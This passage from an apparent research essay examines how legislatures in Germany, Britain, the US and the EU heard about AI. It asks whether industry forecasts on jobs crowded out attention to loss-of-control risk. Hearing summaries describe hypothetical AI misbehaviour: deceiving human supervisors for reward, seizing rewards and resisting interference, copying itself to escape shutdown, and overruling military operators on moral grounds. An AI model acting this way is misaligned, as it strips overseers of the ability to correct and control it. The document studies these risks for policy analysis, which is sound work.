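The Bundestag also has a permanent office for technology assessment, but for its main inquiry into AI it used a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), a temporary body whose members include outside experts. These experts take part in the deliberations and help write the report, whereas a witness at a hearing usually just answers questions for an hour or two.

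The Bundestag set up the commission in June 2018 with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Each party received seats in proportion to its size and put forward a matching number of experts. The Christian Democrats had seven members, the Social Democrats four, and the other four parties two each. Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat, chaired it.

The commission's experts worked for employers with different interests, and none was known mainly for work on control risk. Andrea Martin worked for IBM, Sebastian Wieczorek for the software company SAP and Wolfgang Ecker for the chip maker Infineon. Susanne Dehmel came from Bitkom, the trade association for digital companies, and Lothar Schröder from the services union ver.di. Antonio Krüger and Aljoscha Burchardt worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which companies and public bodies support. Others came from universities,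 including the computer scientists Hannah Bast and Katharina Zweig and the ethicist Alexander Filipović.

Members divided the subject among six project groups, which covered the economy, the state, health, mobility, the media, and work, education and research combined. None dealt with safety or the long-term future, so anyone who wanted to discuss losing control of AI had to do it under another heading. The commission met mostly in private, which may have made members more candid but makes it harder to know whether anyone raised loss of control and failed to persuade the rest.

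The commission's final report, published in autumn 2020, runs to about 800 pages. The commission expected AI to change tasks and occupations but did not predict mass unemployment. It emphasised further training and the involvement of employees and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in German companies. In 2021 the Bundestag passed a law making it easier for works councils to bring in an expert when an employer introduces AI. The government had its own reasons for this law, so the commission may not deserve much credit, but the law shows how readily German politicians could turn a concern about AI at work into a legal right.

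The commission's main principle on control was that AI should serve people and leave them responsible for important decisions. It favoured stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Like the government's AI strategy of 2018, it concentrated on narrow AI. This focus was useful for questions such as whether a clerk can overrule a program that rejects a benefit claim, but much less so for deciding what to do about a system whose makers cannot reliably correct it.

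### Whether permanent advisers changed the subject

There is some evidence that they did. The European Parliament credited STOA's staff with helping to draft the charter attached to its resolution. The charter tells designers to include "kill switches" and describes robots that track which actions they can undo, so that a user can return them to a safe state. These control measures stayed in the annex after members had cut the warning that would have explained their importance. In Germany, Schröder's seat guaranteed that a trade unionist took part throughout the inquiry, while the Commons committee had questioned nobody from a union in 2016.

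The evidence against a large effect on control risk is stronger. STOA's published conclusions did not mention machines escaping human control, so the study probably was not the source of Delvaux's warning. Of the three parliaments, France's had the most firmly established advisory office and produced the most dismissive report. The Commons committee, which relied mainly on volunteers and a few invited witnesses, heard from a specialist on control risk, while the Bundestag gave none of its 19 expert seats to one.

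An advisory body can study a subject for longer than the two afternoons a committee might give it, but it usually passes on what most experts believe, and in these years most still thought general AI was far away. German parties also had little reason to use one of their few expert seats on a danger that none of them was campaigning about. Three parliaments are too few to separate the effect of their advisers from the effect of the period.

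In April 2020, after Delvaux had left the Parliament, François-Xavier Bellamy, a French conservative, proposed an amendment that repeated her phrase about machines surpassing people as a reason for human control and verification of AI decisions (Parltrack, *4 Amendments of François-Xavier Bellamy related to 2020/2015(INI)*, 2020). That October the Parliament asked for rules that would let people regain full control of high-risk systems, if necessary by altering or halting them. On the same day it adopted a separate resolution on liability, written by Voss, which rejected legal personality for AI.

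## What studies of framing and influence have measured

Transcripts record what witnesses told legislators about AI, but they rarely show whether the answers changed what members did. Political scientists have looked for influence by counting keywords in tweets and speeches, emailing thousands of legislative offices, and sorting witnesses by employer. Most of this work starts in 2017 or later, after Frey and Osborne and Accenture had published their forecasts, and little of it counts control risk separately from other worries.

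### Three frames in five million tweets

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared how the public, Congress and the press described AI from 2017 to 2019. It used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. AI was a minor subject for Congress. Roughly one in 750 of the about 1.1 million tweets members sent in those years was about AI, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted ever mentioned it.

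Schiff used lists of keywords to detect three frames. Words such as "economy", "invest" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame, "bias", "privacy" and "rights" marked the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "military" marked the competition frame. A text could contain several frames or none.

| Frame | Public tweets | Congress tweets | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 925,642 (19%) | 417 (28%) | 5,170 (90%) |
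| Ethics | 242,804 (5%) | 413 (28%) | 3,921 (68%) |
| Competition | 189,640 (4%) | 187 (13%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are high mainly because a long article is more likely than a tweet to contain at least one keyword. Innovation and ethics were almost equally common in Congress's AI tweets overall, but the ethics frame rose from almost none of them in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. Competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. If company forecasts had fixed members' attention on growth, the ethics frame should not have become so much more common while those forecasts were spreading.

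The ethics frame covers too much to test the claim about control risk. Schiff's list of ethics terms included "safe" and "human control", but also "unemploy" and "displac" (for displaced and displacement), so fear of losing control of AI and fear of layoffs would both have counted as ethics. Talk about jobs was split, with lost jobs under ethics and productivity under innovation. A tweet warning that AI had the potential to escape human control would have counted under both frames, because "potential" was on the innovation list.

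Schiff checked 1,000 public tweets and 1,000 congressional tweets by hand, and the keywords matched these judgements well, so the difficulty is with the categories rather than the sorting. Schiff used three frames for simplicity and noted that a separate "AI safety" frame became prominent only in the 2020s. But a 2017 study by the Department of Homeland Security had already used seven frames, including "Threat to Humanity".

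### Whether the public led Congress

Schiff also tested which group, members of Congress or the public, was following the other's attention to AI. If members respond to the public, they should tweet more about AI in weeks when the public does. Because interest in AI was growing everywhere, both groups' tweets about it could rise together even if neither group influenced the other. Schiff therefore removed the long-term trends, accounted for each week's tendency to resemble the last, and checked whether the remaining ups and downs in the two groups' tweets matched.

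For AI in general, members of Congress did tweet more when the public did. In a week when public tweets rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), members sent about 1.5 more AI tweets, 22% above the baseline. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) could easily have been due to chance. A similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only about 2% more from the public. Coverage in *The New York Times* also went with more tweets from Congress, 13% overall and 18% for innovation. A further test of whether one group's tweets predicted another's in later weeks gave similar results for the public's role.

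Schiff concluded that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics or foreign competition. The result for ethics is less clear than this suggests, because there was still an increase of 13%, and the test did not show a real difference between that and the 20% for innovation. Schiff acknowledged that a news story could also have prompted both the public and Congress to discuss AI in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also probably younger, more educated and more often male than typical voters, and many may work with AI.

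The analysis leaves out consultancies, lobbyists and hearing witnesses, so it can help determine whether members were following the public, but not whether they were following the firms that produced the forecasts.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on influence with a non-partisan AI think tank. They emailed the offices of all American state legislators, more than 7,300 of them, and assigned six versions of the email at random. Some offices got a story, others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only background on the think tank. Within each group, some emails stressed economic and international competition and others stressed ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

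The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked a link to learn more, or registered for or attended an online seminar that December. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background email and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, for example, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to a story. Legislatures with more staff and money responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy.

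In both parties, the ethical emails drew as much engagement as the economic ones, which suggests that legislators were interested in more than growth. If offices were equally willing to open either kind of email, then what reached them depended partly on what people chose to send. But none of the emails were about control risk, and in 2021 people warning about it would have struggled to find a real case as vivid as Williams's arrest.

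Schiff and Schiff showed that an unsolicited email can get a few minutes of an office's attention, which is a necessary but small step towards influence. A click doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind, and an aide may have done the clicking. Zelizer's experiment with personal briefings went further by measuring which bills legislators publicly supported.

### The survey of state legislators

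The same researchers followed up with a questionnaire, which they and a third colleague described in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). They invited 7,355 state legislators to take part in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered by early 2022, a response rate of about 2%.

Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest agreed that its benefits were tremendous and its risks not too hard to address. The parties differed little on either question but disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favouring formal government regulation.

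The legislators also ranked seven sources by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties placed "academic researchers and think tanks" second on average for ethical questions and third for security and competitiveness. This is evidence that legislators wanted to hear from people other than companies, but the category combines university professors with policy institutes that technology firms fund. The ranking shows whom legislators thought they should listen to, which may differ from whom they heard.

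Even a random sample of 129 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the offices that answered a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than the 98% that didn't. The results date from a year before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject in the news. They show that not all state legislators were enthusiastic about AI's economic promise, but they don't show where members got their opinions or what they thought of control risk.

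Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four state laws on AI came about, and one case shows how the framing of a problem can change the remedy. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement that its workings be public, and passed the bill unanimously. One of the bill's strongest supporters ran the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business to such software. Commercial interests therefore sometimes draw legislators' attention to the faults of AI that competes with them.

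### Counting witnesses by employer

Witness lists should show which outside sources had the opportunity to steer legislators. The available counts cover particular hearings and meetings, and the results differ from one to the next.

| Occasion | People | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Six Senate hearings on AI oversight, 2023–24 | 21 | About 10 from the technology industry |
| First seven Senate AI forums, 2023 | 127 | 13 from unions |
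| Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 from companies or investors, 5 from universities, 1 from a union |
| Senate forum on national security | 21 | 11 from companies, investors or a trade association, 1 from a union |
| Colorado bill on AI in insurance, 2021 | 26 | 14 from insurance or business, 12 from civil rights, consumer or economic justice groups |

The first row comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of the hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Leach wrote that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But Leach counts 21 witnesses in the description of methods and writes in the findings that industry supplied ten of sixteen, so industry's share is either 48% or 63%. The ten also appear to include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, two professors whom Leach lists under both academia and industry.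 Without them, companies supplied eight of 21 witnesses, or 38%. This is far above the 9% that Ban and colleagues found for corporations in all hearings, but much too low to call overwhelming.

Leach also read the transcripts for common themes and found three: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead. Leach gave examples of each theme but did not count how often it came up. Senators sometimes repeated the industry's hopes without its reservations. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet. At a later hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is a plausible example of influence, but Leach had no record of what the senators believed beforehand. Leach's main worry was that such talk hid present harms, such as discrimination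 and energy use, rather than the risk of losing control of AI. One of the largest economic claims Leach quoted, that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems.

Majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues organised the Senate forums, a series of closed meetings, in late 2023. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, reported 165 guests over nine sessions. Miller (2023) listed the guests' names and employers in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Unions supplied about 10% of the guests at the first seven sessions, more than four times their usual share of hearing witnesses. At the session on doomsday scenarios, Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability of catastrophe from general AI. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero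 were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

Russell's observation links money to reassurance more directly than any other in these counts, but it is one participant's impression of a private meeting, and Russell was arguing for the other side. The link could also run the other way, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it or build it.

In Colorado, the insurance bill passed on a party-line vote after hearings with no academic witnesses. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics made it easier for Republicans to agree. The votes could also have differed because the insurance bill regulated private companies, while the facial recognition bill mostly restricted police and schools.

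Researchers could count AI witnesses across Congress. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists 3,569 people, most with their employers, but someone would first have to identify the hearings on AI. Even a complete count would only show who had a chance to influence legislators. A company scientist who warned of losing control of AI would count the same as a company lobbyist who dismissed the idea.

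### What parliaments talk about

Studies of speeches address the question more directly, because they measure what legislators themselves chose to talk about. The largest, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used keywords in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then had a language model pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to work. A person also labelled 538 speeches, and the model agreed with that person about 98% of the time on whether a speech was relevant.

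Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of them that connected AI to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about two in every 1,000 to nearly six.

Of the responses members proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were to encourage or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers, and 2.3% to compensate people who lost out. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, while 80% to 86% of such speeches from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Some speeches did both. Parties in government were more hopeful than parties in opposition.

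Legislators seem to have fitted AI into what their parties already believed about business and workers. The pattern is hard to explain if they simply absorbed what consultants told them, since members of all these parties could read the same forecasts. But Chueri and Törnberg sorted only the speeches about work into frames. The other 14,000 or so speeches could have been about the risk of losing control of AI, deepfakes or driverless tractors, so the study cannot show whether talk about jobs replaced talk about control.

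*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covered fewer legislatures over a longer period, from 2014 to 2024. The study found that debate rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. The US Congress focused more on defence, Singapore's parliament on innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament on ethical rules. Economic sources were available in all three places, but economic themes stood out only in Singapore.

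Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its basic story about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT appeared. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Goldmann's institute, CAIS, describes that story as one in which AI had great potential and governments could manage it if they coordinated their rules. A legislature with such a settled view would have been slow to respond to any new informant, whether a consultancy or a safety researcher.

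Daniel Stone of Cambridge University makes the strongest claim for industry influence in *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), which examined 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Stone found that metaphors of journeys, races, war and building dominated, and argued that companies used them deliberately while campaigners did not. But shared metaphors are weak evidence of who influenced whom. Politicians were already describing technology as a race against Japan in 1983, without prompting from AI companies.

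### The argument that outside sources set the agenda

Spelled out, the claim that early informants steered legislators away from control risk needs four things to be true:

1. People and firms with a stake in AI supplied much of what legislators first heard about it.
2. They stressed jobs, productivity and competition more than control risk.
3. Legislators adopted this emphasis because of what they heard.
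4. The attention they gave to jobs and productivity came at the expense of control risk.

The claim about supply has good support. Companies produced the best-known growth forecasts and sent witnesses to most of the early hearings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that companies also shape the research that officials rely on. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. The paper also argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in delaying action by casting doubt on the risks. This evidence shows that companies had a motive and the means to shape officials' views, but not that they succeeded.

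The evidence about emphasis is mixed. The growth forecasts left out the risk of losing control of AI, but the Microsoft and OpenAI witnesses at Senator Cruz's hearing wrote more about safety than growth. The think tank ITIF played down both that risk and job losses.

It is much harder to establish whether legislators adopted what they heard, because they choose their informants. Ban and colleagues argue that party competition shapes where members look for information. For a May 2025 House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation and American leadership, the US Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, planned to warn against regulation, while the Democrats' witness planned to defend state laws, according to R Street's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. If a chairman who dislikes regulation invites witnesses who agree,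 their testimony will match the chairman's later votes without having caused them. The party differences in parliamentary speeches are also consistent with legislators favoring informants who share their views. So is Listokin's study of a proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI rules, in which Republicans in Congress stressed competitiveness and security while Democrats stressed privacy, fairness and children's safety.

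The idea that concern about jobs displaced concern about control risk has the least support. Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying shows how this could happen, but total attention to AI was growing quickly, which left room for more than one concern. In tweets by members of Congress, the ethics and competition frames grew together. None of these studies tracked talk about jobs and talk about control risk separately in the same legislature, which would be necessary to show that one replaced the other.

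### Other explanations for the same record

Legislators may have talked about jobs because voters did. The tweets partly fit this explanation, because the public used the innovation frame almost four times as often as the ethics frame, and Congress followed the public most clearly on economic matters. But Schiff counted fears about employment under ethics, not innovation. This explanation and the steering argument can also both be partly true, since voters got their worries from somewhere. A truck driver who had read that machines threatened 47% of jobs, for example, was passing on Frey and Osborne's estimate.

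Sincere expert opinion explains the reassurances better than commercial interest does. Most academics before 2020 thought AGI was far off, and some of the most dismissive advice came from public bodies with nothing to sell, such as the Government Accountability Office and the French parliament's science office. Legislators who wanted to listen to academics, as the state legislators later said they did, would have heard much the same thing from academics and companies. If so, outside sources influenced legislators by passing on an honest mistake about how fast AI would improve.

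Committees also tend to ask about subjects within their remit. For example, the Joint Economic Committee held the hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*. The committee's remit is a more plausible explanation for that topic than a consultancy's influence. This explanation works well for particular hearings and for the European Parliament's focus on liability, but less well for a committee with a broad remit, such as the Commons science committee, which could have spent more of its report on control if its members had wanted to.

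China also drew attention without a consultant's help. After its government published its AI plan in 2017, members of Congress increasingly framed AI as a competition in their tweets, with almost no sign that they were following the public. Schiff suggests that they may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts instead. Some of those experts worked at think tanks that took money from arms manufacturers, so China's rise explains why the subject came up but not necessarily how members came to see it as a race.

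A better experiment could test directly whether hearing about one subject reduces legislators' attention to another. Researchers could randomly assign offices to receive a briefing on AI and jobs, one on control risk, or both, then count the questions each member asked in committee about each subject over the following year. If members who received both briefings asked less about control than those briefed only on control, that would be evidence that hearing about jobs reduced their attention to control.

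## Company heads and safety researchers as witnesses since 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. He told senators that AI could do great harm, but said little about how people might lose control of it. Two professors explained how that could happen to the same subcommittee ten weeks later, and former OpenAI insiders added to their account in 2024.

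### The Senate before Altman

In March 2023 the Senate's homeland security committee questioned three witnesses about AI, none of them from an AI company. Its record, *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* (2023), is a good guide to what senators were hearing just before Altman testified. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran a civil liberties group, described a Michigan computer system that had wrongly classified up to 40,000 unemployment insurance claims as fraudulent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained how a hiring program had learned to reject women. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, warned that AI could help people make cyber weapons, disinformation and new pathogens.

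Matheny came closest to discussing the risk of losing control of AI. In the seventh of his eight recommendations, he said that federal agencies should buy systems with safeguards against "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries". He knew the larger argument well, since he had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. But he stressed misuse, as the risk institutes had in 2018.

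The Republicans also lost their witness at the hearing. Senator Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. The chairman, Gary Peters, said that witnesses had to appear in person and that Peterson's name had arrived at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Johnson read aloud parts of Peterson's statement, which was mostly about surveillance and faked videos, and announced that no Republicans would attend.

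### Altman and Marcus on jobs and control

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who had founded AI companies and often criticised the field. The chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening remarks that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

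Blumenthal then read Altman a sentence from a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs. Altman had meant extinction, but he answered about jobs, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better. Montgomery described IBM's plan to train 30 million people by 2030.

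Marcus was less optimistic about jobs. He said that new technology had always created new professions, but that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He then told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. The next senator asked about elections.

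It is hard to blame a company for this change of subject, because the senator himself took Altman's warning about extinction as a warning about jobs. But Altman did not correct him, and gave even a vague answer only after a critic of the industry pressed for one.

Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Among other reforms, Altman proposed tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild". This test bears directly on control risk, because switching off the original would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers its makers do not run. Altman did not explain this, and Kennedy did not ask him to.

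| Subject | Altman | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Some will disappear, and better ones will replace them | AGI will replace a large fraction of them |
| When the most serious dangers might arrive | Unsure, but "maybe not super far" away | AGI perhaps in 50 years; systems that improve themselves in two years or twenty |
| Control | Test whether models can copy themselves and escape | Existing systems are already "difficult to control", and internet access will make them more so |
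| Remedy | An agency to license the most capable models, safety tests, independent audits | Review before wide release, an agency that can recall products, safety research |

Marcus's estimate of 50 years now looks far too long, but his advice did not depend on it. He worried about AutoGPT, free software that let GPT-4 take actions on the internet instead of only answering questions. Altman's description of AI as a tool under its user's control fits the agents of 2026 much less well than it fit a chatbot.

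Near the end Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, listed the dangers he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. His list left out loss of control, although Marcus had said a little earlier that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks" and Altman had agreed that they should discuss them.

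### Russell, Bengio and Amodei, 25 July 2023

By July Blumenthal had changed his emphasis. He told the subcommittee that the image of an intelligent machine "out of control" riveted people's attention, and that he wanted a new agency to pay for research on countermeasures. He named a system that resists being turned off as one of the dangers. He still counted lost jobs among the worst nightmares, as Hendrix's transcript of the July hearing (2023) shows.

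Stuart Russell gave the clearest account of the risk of losing control of AI. He had spent most of the previous decade asking how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He said the basic difficulty is that a system given a badly chosen goal will pursue it anyway, like King Midas getting exactly what he had asked for. Social media companies, for example, had trained programs to maximise clicks, and the programs had learned to do so by manipulating users. He said the problem was worse with language models because nobody knew what their goals were. They learn to imitate people, and may pick up human goals in the process.

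Russell asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force companies to recall systems that broke the rules. No agency could match the industry's budget, which he put at about $10 billion a month, ten times the National Science Foundation's. But a company that might have to withdraw its main product would have good reason to spend its own money understanding it.

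Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told senators that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. He said that governments could reduce the danger at four points: who can use a system, whether its goals match human ones, how capable it is, and what it can act on. The list was useful to legislators because precautions at one point can offset a weakness at another. For example, a laboratory that is unsure of a capable system's goals can keep it off the internet.

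Bengio thought good regulation might make a "rogue AI" a hundred times less likely. He did not show his calculation. If the risk without rules were 10%, it would fall to 0.1%, which is still too high for a disaster on that scale. He therefore also wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defences.

Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, divided the dangers of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term. He classed autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a long-term danger and devoted his opening statement to the medium-term ones. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected AI to be able to supply the rest within two or three years. He later said that truly autonomous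 AI would take longer, but perhaps not much longer. His first recommendation was to secure the supply of AI chips against American adversaries.

None of the three could point to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control. Amodei had test results, but senators had to take his summary of them on trust. Russell had a real example in social media algorithms, though researchers still argue about how much they cause polarisation. Bengio's forecast was an expert's judgement, and a sceptical senator could fairly have asked why it had changed so much so quickly.

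The senators mostly asked about other things. In the first round of questions, Blumenthal asked about elections, Amy Klobuchar about faked political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and country musicians. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. He also worried about control, specifically control of AI by "just a handful of companies". In the second round he asked about Taiwan's chip factories and about workers in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT.

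Only Blumenthal returned to the subject of machines acting on their own. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures in time, and whether the law should require "safety brakes" that could shut a system down. Amodei supported the idea. He said the science of testing was so young that companies would probably, at least once, wrongly declare a system safe. Blumenthal's interest mattered because he was the chairman and could call more hearings.

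### Former insiders, 17 September 2024

For this hearing Blumenthal called four people who had worked inside AI companies or overseen one. He recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him there would be safeguards. Hawley said that the executives who made rosy predictions "always seem to have a very significant financial interest", and that these witnesses had much less of one (Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*).

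Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. She said outsiders took talk of human-level AI for science fiction or marketing, while people in the leading companies regarded it as a serious goal. Many of them, she said, thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. Many of the same people thought success could lead to human extinction. Greg Brockman had told House members something similar in 2018, but he was easier to suspect of promoting OpenAI because he had co-founded it.

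Toner also disputed the argument that it was too early to regulate because the science was immature. She said the companies were admitting that they did not know how their systems worked, when the systems would become smarter than people, or how to keep them from doing massive harm. She saw this as a reason to start with modest rules. She proposed transparency requirements, outside audits, whistleblower protection, clearer liability, more research on testing and more technical experts in government.

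William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after working there for three years on methods for understanding and controlling AI. He described a weakness in how companies train their models. Human supervisors reward a model when it appears to be doing the right thing, so a sufficiently capable model could earn the reward by deceiving them, or could behave well until its release. OpenAI had set up a team to solve this problem, but he said the team no longer existed and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

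Saunders thought AGI might be possible in as little as three years. His evidence was that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. OpenAI's account was more modest. The model had needed 10,000 attempts at each problem to reach gold-medal level, and had scored near the middle under the contest's limit of 50. But Saunders was right that models were improving quickly, and AI has since gone far beyond school contests. His claims about OpenAI's security were more immediately useful to senators. He said that for long periods hundreds of employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

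The other two witnesses had different concerns. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, was known for model cards, short documents that describe what a system can and cannot do. Saunders said the four witnesses could agree on remedies even if they worried about different harms. He and Toner both asked for whistleblower protection and outside testing or audits, which would help a committee worried about bias as much as one worried about extinction.

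Blumenthal and Hawley had already written a framework with licences, an independent oversight body and liability for companies, but it was still a draft sixteen months after Altman's testimony.

### What British committees wrote down

British MPs heard a blunt version of the argument before members of Congress did. In January 2023, Michael Osborne returned to the Commons science committee with his Oxford colleague Michael Cohen, who told MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Cohen compared such a system to a dog trained with treats, which learns to do what its owner wants until it finds the cupboard where the treats are kept. A machine that learns from rewards might likewise take control of the rewards, and then have a reason to keep people from interfering.

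The committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published *The governance of artificial intelligence* as an interim report in August 2023. It listed twelve challenges for government, beginning with bias and privacy, including employment, and ending with the "existential challenge". The committee attributed the fear of existential danger to "some people" and did not endorse it, but told ministers that they needed a policy on it. The 2016 report had mentioned the danger only in its introduction.

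The House of Lords moved the other way. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), its Communications and Digital Committee judged that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years (by early 2027), and probably not within ten. It complained that the government had become too attached to a narrow idea of AI safety and was neglecting AI's opportunities. Unlike the Lords committee of 2018, it estimated the risk before setting it aside.

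Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, also questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In his published work, he argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligent system reliably, so people should not build one. The committee can recommend safeguards against the harms it usually deals with, invasions of privacy and discrimination, but if he is right, no safeguard would be enough to make a superintelligent system safe.

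### Growth and China after 2023

Economic growth stayed on Congress's agenda after legislators began hearing about control risk. In June 2024 the Joint Economic Committee met to discuss how AI could increase growth. That December a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published a long report on AI policy. It has separate chapters on the workforce, small business, farming, health care and energy, but none on control risk, even though Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee had been hearing about it for more than a year.

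Company heads changed their message as the political mood changed. In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired, at a hearing about beating China. Altman had asked two years earlier for an agency to license powerful models, but he now said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead, *The Washington Post* reported.

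A month later, the House select committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, who said he expected transformative AI by the end of 2026. Several members then asked about superintelligence, and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether authoritarian governments might lose control of their own systems. The committee's focus on China helped members raise safety concerns, because those already worried about Chinese AI could easily ask what would happen if its makers lost control of it, although that focus is often blamed for crowding out such concerns.

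### A roundtable and a panel, April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reported that the discussion turned "toward the existential" as members described their anxieties. Many of these anxieties were practical. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic fakes.

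John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had concluded that doing so was immoral. He approached the problem of control from a soldier's point of view. Safety researchers more often describe machines with bad goals, but a system that overrules its operators for good reasons is also out of their control.

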